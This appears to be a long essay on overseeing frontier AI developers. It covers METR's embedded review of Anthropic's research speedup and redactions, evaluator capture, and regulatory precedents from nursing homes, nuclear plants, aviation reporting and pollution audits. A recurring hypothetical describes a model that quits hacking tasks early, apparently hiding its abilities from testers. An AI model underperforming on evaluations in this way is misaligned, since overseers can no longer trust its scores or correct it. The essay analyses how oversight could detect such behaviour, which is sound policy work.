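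METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but Tadepalli's point is about compute used for experiments. He infers from Anthropic's incentives that the company used extra compute this way, while METR saw data on how the company worked. METR may have a good answer to him, but outsiders can't judge that because METR can't give its full reasons in public.

### Just under two

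METR also published a review that day of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. After reading both the public and private versions of the report, METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The public and private versions gave different impressions of how close Anthropic was to a twofold speedup from AI. In public, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

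METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two." Anthropic's public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2 and the company thought its estimate was probably too high. But a reader would have thought the company was safely below the threshold, when its own analysts considered it plausible that they had passed it.

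METR found this by comparing two versions of a document, which took no special feel for AI research. Brundage and colleagues wanted deeper audits to include interviews, and the interviews at Anthropic probably helped METR decide what was causing the speedup. But in this case a private document provided what advocates of embedding expect to come from people, because its writers had recorded their doubts for a smaller audience.

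### Evidence the public could not read

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from both documents. In the acceleration assessment, it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. This included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

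Anthropic said it had withheld confidential details that might help its rivals move faster. This is a serious reason, because if the danger is that companies are improving their models too quickly, a detailed account of how one of them did it could increase that danger. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets, and Anthropic alone decided what to remove. Readers can't tell whether a missing passage would have helped a rival build a dangerous model sooner or only helped it compete.

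Much of what Anthropic removed consisted of figures and forecasts that somebody had already written down, so it was not tacit in the usual sense. (Collins would still count such secrets as relational tacit knowledge for the people who lack them.) Publishing everything would still not have solved the whole problem. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its staff and Anthropic's were both quite unsure how to put it together. Their sense of which measures to trust probably came partly from the interviews, and a spreadsheet would not have conveyed it.

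So METR gained access to knowledge that most overseers never see, but only a few people benefited. Even Cotra, a colleague of the evaluators, had not seen the unredacted report and had to work from the public text.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads METR as implying that its published argument is only "the legible case" and that the hidden case is stronger. He may be right, but a reader who accepts this is trusting METR's judgment of evidence that someone else might have found weaker. He praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation and suggests that Congress subpoena the full report.

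Before METR published its findings, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgment. Many people hoped that outside evaluators would "verify" companies' claims about safety, but the companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify, and no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. An accountant can give a short opinion on a company's books because other accountants broadly agree on how to reach one. If two AI evaluators disagreed about the same secret evidence, the rest of the field could not find out which was wrong.

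The redactions were still better than unmarked omissions. A company that leaves something out of its own report seldom says so, but METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that published analysis supports the 1.9 figure and that they must take the 80 percent figure largely on trust.

### Whose side the evaluator is on

Working close to a company for months could lead to capture, in which overseers drift toward the interests or outlook of those they oversee. American nuclear plants also have resident inspectors, but the government employs them, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own evaluators. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares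 to the public.

A company can influence an evaluator without paying it. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly to analyze data. METR needs access to do its work, and it acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had also discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

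Evaluators who gradually adopt a company's outlook are harder to detect than those who take its money. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, yet by October it had concluded something close to what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. The obvious explanation is that the evaluators saw good evidence and changed their minds, which is what embedding is supposed to achieve. But people who spend eleven weeks with colleagues who all believe something may also start to believe it for weaker reasons. An outsider would need to see the evidence to tell which happened, and Anthropic redacted much of it.

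METR's behavior gives some reassurance that it was not captured. It told readers that Anthropic's public wording was less informative than it could have been, and that the models might have crossed a threshold even though the company's report indicated otherwise. It also disclosed that Anthropic had canceled part of the investigation, a check of how the company divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR reached a conclusion. A captured evaluator would have had good reason to leave this out. Still, an evaluator that depends on a company's permission cannot insist on an answer, however independent its staff are.

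Disclosure is also Apollo Research's main safeguard at OpenAI. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency." OpenAI's protocols add disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. Fixed rules suit these subjects because a reader who knows nothing about AI can understand that an evaluator received a job offer or that a company canceled an evaluation. The rules don't show whether the evaluator's judgment was sound, but they make it easier to notice some reasons it might not be.

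Several evaluators could in principle check one another. METR now works inside both companies, so it can compare them, though it could also lose access to either one. At OpenAI, Apollo Research and Transluce mostly examine different things, so neither is likely to catch the other's mistakes.

### Whether staff can talk

An evaluator working inside an AI company learns little if employees are afraid to talk. An engineer fired for breaking the company's confidentiality rules might reply that he was only doing his job by answering an evaluator's questions.

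Outsiders could not tell who was right without knowing what he had shared and what he had permission to share. A company has to protect some secrets, and a safety researcher who shares them carelessly could do real damage. A company can also enforce a legitimate rule more strictly against people who have become inconvenient.

For embedded evaluators, the effect on the remaining staff might matter as much as the facts of such a case. An employee who isn't sure what she may disclose has a reason to say less than the rules allow. To explain to an evaluator why her model's mistakes look odd, the hypothetical researcher may have to describe how earlier versions behaved or how the company trained this one. If she believes a colleague lost his job over a similar conversation, she could decide that a vague suspicion isn't worth the risk, even if the company wouldn't have objected.

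The law gives little help to a researcher who wants to tell an evaluator about a doubt she can't yet explain. California's whistleblower protection is meant for reports of serious danger, not for ordinary remarks between specialists such as "these mistakes look odd." Boeing's representatives now have a legal right to talk to the FAA, but AI companies let evaluators in voluntarily, so each company writes its own rules about what staff may tell them. OpenAI's November protocols at least treat discussions with employees as a separate subject. A precise written rule would be useful because the researcher would be freer to mention her doubt if she knew exactly what she was allowed to say.

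## Oversight designs that leave room for judgment

A precise rule about what staff may tell an evaluator can protect their judgment instead of replacing it. Regulators in older industries have tried to build whole oversight systems that do the same. Different systems rely on the judgment of inspectors, companies' own managers, colleagues from other plants, frontline staff or private firms. The evidence for these designs is uneven, and each has failed somewhere.

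### Thirty-one standards or five hundred

In 1987 Australia began inspecting nursing homes against 31 broad standards, including one on whether staff respected residents' dignity and another on whether the home felt homelike. The United States had more than 500 federal rules in 1986, and most American inspectors checked over a thousand, including state rules. John and Valerie Braithwaite, two Australian social scientists, were so embarrassed by their country's vague standards that they made excuses for them to American regulators.

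Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, report that the vague standards were more reliable, meaning that two inspectors who visited the same nursing home were more likely to reach the same verdict, though both could still be wrong.

To test this, a senior nurse visited each of about 50 Australian homes during the government team's normal inspection. She and the team rated the home separately, without discussing the standards. Agreement between their total scores was 0.93, where 1 is perfect, and rose to 0.96 after they compared notes. They even gave the same rating for "homelike environment" in 88 percent of homes. Three American studies had found much less agreement.

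| Study | What researchers compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, about 50 homes | Total scores from a team and a nurse on the same visit | 0.93 |
| Wisconsin, 20 homes | Problems cited by state and federal inspectors, about a month apart | Both cited 8% of the problems |
| Tennessee, 21 homes | Rules cited by two state teams, a day apart | The second team cited 25% of the rules the first had cited |
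| New York and Massachusetts, 13 homes | Problems cited by two teams on the same visit | Both cited 58% of the problems |

These figures exaggerate the gap because they measure different things. Suppose two inspectors each cite 25 of 500 rules and have none in common. Their total scores match and they agree on 450 rules, or 90 percent, but their citations don't overlap at all. The Australian test also covered only two states and compared inspectors within each one. Braithwaite and Braithwaite concede that their hypothesis may be wrong, but they would be surprised if it were, partly because the project's researchers had watched 103 inspections in the two countries.

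The American inspectors in the study could not keep so many rules in mind. "We use 10 percent of them repeatedly," one said. Inspectors usually decided that something was wrong and then looked for a rule to cite. They could often choose between citing a rule the home had broken before, which made the violation serious, and citing one that carried no real consequences. The long list was supposed to limit their discretion but gave them more of it. One team found dietary problems so bad that it wanted a dietitian, who could not come before the federal deadline. The team marked every dietary rule as met, and the dietitian found many violations two weeks later.

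Australian teams could discuss all 31 standards. They listed what they had seen for and against each one, then explained their ratings to the home's managers, who could respond. They also relied heavily on residents' views. Managers of one chain complained that two homes serving identical food had received different ratings, but the standard depended on whether residents liked the food, and residents of the two homes could reasonably disagree.

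In 2005 John Braithwaite watched an inspector notice an old dressing that was curling at the edges. The resident said that no nurse had checked the wound since somebody put the dressing on. Without mentioning this, the inspector asked the nurse in charge how she kept track of wounds. The nurse said she used the incident report, but this wound wasn't in it. Only one other resident had a wound, and two cases seemed too few to establish a pattern. The inspector therefore asked for the file of a resident who had recently died, a step that a written protocol would hardly have included. Staff had not followed up any of the three wounds in their notes.

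Australian inspectors overlooked other problems because they had no protocol. American inspectors had to watch staff hand out medicines, and often found error rates of 10 percent or more. Australian inspections consistently missed such errors. The Braithwaites wanted Australia to copy some of these American checks.

### How Australia's inspections decayed

The inspector with the wound case found the home noncompliant, but she feared that her agency would side with the home. *Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007) gives possible reasons for her fear. Other inspectors said that supervisors changed their findings without explanation. In one home, three inspectors agreed among themselves that the care was poor but reported nothing negative to the managers.

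The government had never paid for enough inspectors to visit every home even once every two years. In the late 1990s it replaced the inspections with accreditation, which usually lasted three years and involved more time reading documents. The new agency reported 98.7 percent compliance in 2004–05, but that figure included homes that had failed an inspection and later fixed the problem. The senior officials who cited such figures were under pressure to show improvement every year. The regulator was gaming a performance measure that it had created from its own inspectors' verdicts.

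In February 2016 two wards at Oakden, a mental health service for older people, met all 44 standards then in force, even though residents there had suffered poor care for years. *Review of National Aged Care Quality Regulatory Processes* (Carnell and Paterson, 2017) calls this "a deeply concerning failure" and reports many complaints that accreditation had become a box-ticking exercise. A royal commission in 2021 blamed substandard care on both bad providers and basic flaws in the system's design, according to COTA, an advocacy group for older Australians.

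The number of standards had risen only from 31 to 44, so a short list does not protect inspectors' judgment by itself. There must also be enough skilled inspectors to apply it, and their superiors must back them. Broad standards may make an inspector easier to overrule, because a supervisor can dispute whether wound care is "poor" but not whether a report arrived late.

Brundage and colleagues also want AI auditors to choose their own methods, and would let companies correct factual errors but not influence the auditors' conclusions. In Australia, inspectors and managers broadly agreed on what the standards meant, because 93 percent of the country's directors of nursing had attended a course on them by the time of the reliability study. AI evaluators have no comparable agreement on what counts as a serious attempt to bring out a model's abilities.

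### Regulating the plan

Government inspectors in American meat plants look at and smell carcasses, but they can't detect bacteria that way. So in 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring each plant to find the points in its own process where it could control contamination. The plant must set a limit at each point, monitor it, and decide in advance what to do if a measurement exceeds the limit. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish this approach from rules that prescribe equipment and rules that prescribe results. The government requires a company to plan, but leaves the content of the plan to the people who know the plant.

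They argue that the approach works best when companies differ widely and regulators have trouble measuring results. AI fits both conditions fairly well, because each new model can behave differently and nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe. The state laws on frontier AI already work roughly this way, as does the shipping code that led companies to produce such thick manuals.

The best evidence comes from the regulation of toxic chemicals. In the 1990s, 14 American states required manufacturers to plan how they would reduce pollution. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared just over 31,000 plants and found that those under the new rules cut their toxic releases more than the others did and were more likely to prevent pollution at its source.

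But these plants reported their own releases, and a plant that expects nobody to check can report lower releases without reducing them. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* concludes that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators could verify them. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash accept that such strategies can work but doubt that their results are large or reliable enough for society to depend on.

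Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, recommend this approach for AI. They argue that a guardrail works because somebody knows where the road goes, and that nobody knows this about AI. For example, a regulator could ban developers from using race as a variable, but a model might still learn to discriminate by using zip codes. They want companies to identify possible harms, plan safeguards, monitor their systems after release and show regulators the records. More dangerous systems would need a stronger leash, such as more frequent monitoring or a regulator's approval of the plan. They would still allow some fixed rules for well-understood dangers, such as requiring a chatbot to offer a crisis hotline to anyone who asks how to hurt themselves.

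One of Coglianese and Crum's examples is the self-driving car that killed a woman crossing an Arizona street at night in 2018. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but couldn't determine what she was. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night. This is plausible, though they offer no evidence that a reviewer would have thought of it.

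They admit that companies may just "go through the motions," so they want audits. They compare the company to an owner walking a dog, who has an interest in believing that the dog is friendly. The hypothetical researcher who distrusts her model's low hacking score could improve such a plan a great deal, for instance by adding that testers must investigate attempts that end early, but the law would not require anyone to ask her.

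### Living at the plant

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had recently begun stationing inspectors at power plants, and after the accident it extended the program to every plant. Most sites now have at least two. These resident inspectors can walk through the plant, sit in on meetings and question operators whenever they like. They hear about small problems that no one would put in a report to the government. To keep them from growing too close to the staff, the NRC limits how long they can stay at one plant, generally to seven years.

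The industry also set up its own peer review body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include experienced staff from other plants, visit each plant for about two weeks roughly every two years. INPO grades each plant and shares the grades with the industry's chief executives, so that a bad manager has to face his peers. It keeps its reports from the public, which makes staff more willing to talk. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied INPO in the early 1990s, called the companies "hostages of each other," because another serious accident anywhere could have shut all of them down.

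Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. Training, equipment and the NRC's own rules also changed in those years, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from resident inspectors or peer review.

Neither prevented the corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002 workers discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving less than half an inch of lining to hold in the pressure. The resident inspectors had known about several symptoms, including filters that kept clogging, but had not connected them to the reactor. The company had also misled the NRC about the condition of the steel.

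NRC staff had suspected cracks at plants of this type and drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down by the end of 2001, but the agency let it run until mid-February 2002. Its inspector general concluded that the agency had delayed the shutdown in large part to spare the company money. The NRC's chairman disputed that conclusion. Rotating the resident inspectors could not have helped, because officials at headquarters made the decision.

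Rotation also throws away local knowledge. A harbor pilot who moved to a new port every few years would never become very good at the job. The loss might be smaller in AI, where knowledge of old models soon goes out of date anyway.

A government could station its own inspectors alongside the evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have invited in, and rotate the inspectors between companies so that they could compare what they saw. INPO's peer review would be harder to copy. When INPO began, most electric utilities had local monopolies and lost nothing by teaching each other. Like the utilities, AI companies may suffer from each other's accidents, but they compete fiercely and would hesitate to let a rival's engineers watch them train a model.

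### Confidential reports

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood what their clearance to approach allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines.

The FAA set up a reporting system, but pilots were reluctant to confess their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licenses. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over the reports. A pilot or air traffic controller describes in ordinary words what happened and why. NASA's analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, can phone the person for more detail before removing the names. The FAA generally does not penalize people for unintentional violations they report within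 ten days, though this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

Such a system suits relational tacit knowledge, which people could put into words if anyone asked. The person reporting doesn't have to know which category the problem belongs to, and a skilled reader can notice that three odd reports from different airports have the same cause. NASA has received more than two million reports. But people choose whether to report, so the totals cannot show how often something happens, and it is hard to measure how many crashes the system has prevented. Some pilots also file mainly to protect themselves from a penalty.

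Reports also improve safety only if somebody acts on them. In November 2018, between the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, an American captain reported through the system that the aircraft's flight manual was "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient," but the MAX kept flying until after the second crash.

Coglianese and Crum cite a confidential FAA reporting channel as a model for AI, and point to an independent group that already keeps a public repository of AI incidents. They favor a mandatory, centralized system. Such a system would catch events that companies would rather hide, but a voluntary one may be better at collecting doubts. The researcher's model has caused no incident, so she has nothing to put on California's incident form. In a system like NASA's, she could describe the early quitting. If testers at two other companies had reported something similar, a reader might realize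 that this kind of model tends to hide its abilities.

But removing her name might not hide her identity. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, but perhaps three people ran this test on this model. Her employer could guess who wrote the report and might accuse her of leaking secrets. So she would need legal protection against retaliation as well as confidentiality, and even that may not be enough. Braithwaite and colleagues report that one Australian advocacy service counted 55 cases of retribution in nursing homes in a small territory between 2001 and 2004. The law would have to cover good-faith doubts that turn out to be mistaken, because she can't know beforehand whether hers is right.

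### A market in regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments license private regulators for AI. The government would set the required outcomes, such as a maximum rate of some kind of harm. Each AI company would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator, which would choose its own methods. Regulators would compete to achieve those outcomes at the lowest cost, and the government would revoke the license of any that fell short.

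A private regulator could pay enough to hire good testers and could change its methods without waiting for a legislature. It could use a checklist for one danger and a skilled interviewer for another. The government would only need to know whether the methods worked.

The danger is that companies would choose the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage investments, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed. Hadfield and Clark expect the government to prevent this by monitoring outcomes, but that is very difficult when the outcome is a catastrophe.

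Suppose a good regulator keeps each company's risk of a disaster at 0.5 percent a year and a lax one lets it rise to 2 percent. If each oversees five companies for five years, the good regulator has an 88 percent chance of seeing no disasters (0.995²⁵ ≈ 0.88), but the lax one still has a 60 percent chance (0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.60). The government would probably learn too late which regulator was lax, and the lax one would be cheaper in the meantime.

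An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a partial solution. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors tended to report levels just under the legal limit. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories polluted less. Brundage and colleagues likewise want AI auditors' pay to depend less on the companies they audit.

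The Indian researchers could recheck a chimney, which is much easier than rechecking a judgment about a model. But a government could give each private regulator several models with planted flaws and count how many of the flaws it finds. This would test skill without waiting for a disaster, although a regulator might get good at finding only planted flaws. Assigning regulators at random would also remove most of the competition that Hadfield and Clark wanted.

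### One requirement, three ways

Suppose a government wants to be sure that a low score on a hacking test reflects what the model can really do. It could write the requirement as a checklist item:

> Before release, did testers fine-tune the model, give it three attempts at each task and read 20 randomly chosen failed attempts? (Yes/No)

It could instead set a goal:

> Before release, the company must find out how well the model can hack when a skilled attacker uses it.

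Or it could ask for a reasoned claim, like those in a safety case, and require somebody to attack it:

> The company must explain why it believes no skilled attacker could get the model over the limit, and what evidence would prove it wrong. An expert chosen by the regulator then has ten working days to test the model and question the testers in private. The company may not release the model until it has answered the expert's objections to the regulator's satisfaction.

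| | Checklist item | Goal | Challenged claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it captures | Steps that somebody knew to write down | Whatever the testers know, if the company uses it | The company's reasons, the testers' doubts and the expert's own |
| What it costs | A few days of testing, and minutes to check | Little or a lot, as the company chooses, plus disputes over whether it did enough | Two weeks of an expert's time, staff time and perhaps a delayed release |
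| How a company could game it | Skim the 20 attempts and tick "yes" | Assume a clumsy attacker | Bury the expert in documents, coach the staff or offer her a job |

The checklist would help the researcher more than its critics might expect. If the model gave up early in a fifth of its failures, 20 random failures would almost certainly include at least one example (1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.99), and she would have time to read them because the rule requires it. But she can then truthfully tick "yes" whatever she found, and the score of 12 percent would not change.

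Under the goal, she has a good argument for running the test again, since a skilled attacker would tell the model to keep trying. Her manager could reply that the company has already done enough. A regulator who disagreed would have to prove that the company had not done enough, probably after the release.

The challenged claim gives her a way to raise her doubt. The company has to state in writing that the model made a real effort on every task, and the expert will ask her whether she believes it. She can mention that the model quit some tasks early, and they can rerun those tasks the same afternoon. She can also show the expert the mistakes that seem odd to her without having to explain why. If the expert sees nothing unusual in them and further tests find no problem, the company can release the model, as it should be able to when a suspicion has no support.

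The same procedure works when the company wants to argue that a model is safer than its score suggests. If the model scores 60 and the researcher thinks the test is misleading, the company can claim that the model is safe anyway, but it has to persuade an expert who loses nothing if the release is late.

All of this depends on having enough experts. If ten companies each release six models a year, and checking one claim takes ten days per model, the work comes to 600 days a year, or about three people working full time. A regulator could staff that. But if each model had 30 such claims to check, the regulator would have to find about 80 people who could recognize a halfhearted attempt at hacking, or its equivalent in biology or another field.

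A regulator would therefore have to save the challenges for the few claims where a mistake would do the most harm, and use checklists where good evidence supports a particular step. It could also combine the two by requiring the company to complete the checklist before the expert arrives. She could then find out in the first hour whether the company skipped the fine-tuning, and spend the rest of the ten days on things nobody thought to put on the list.
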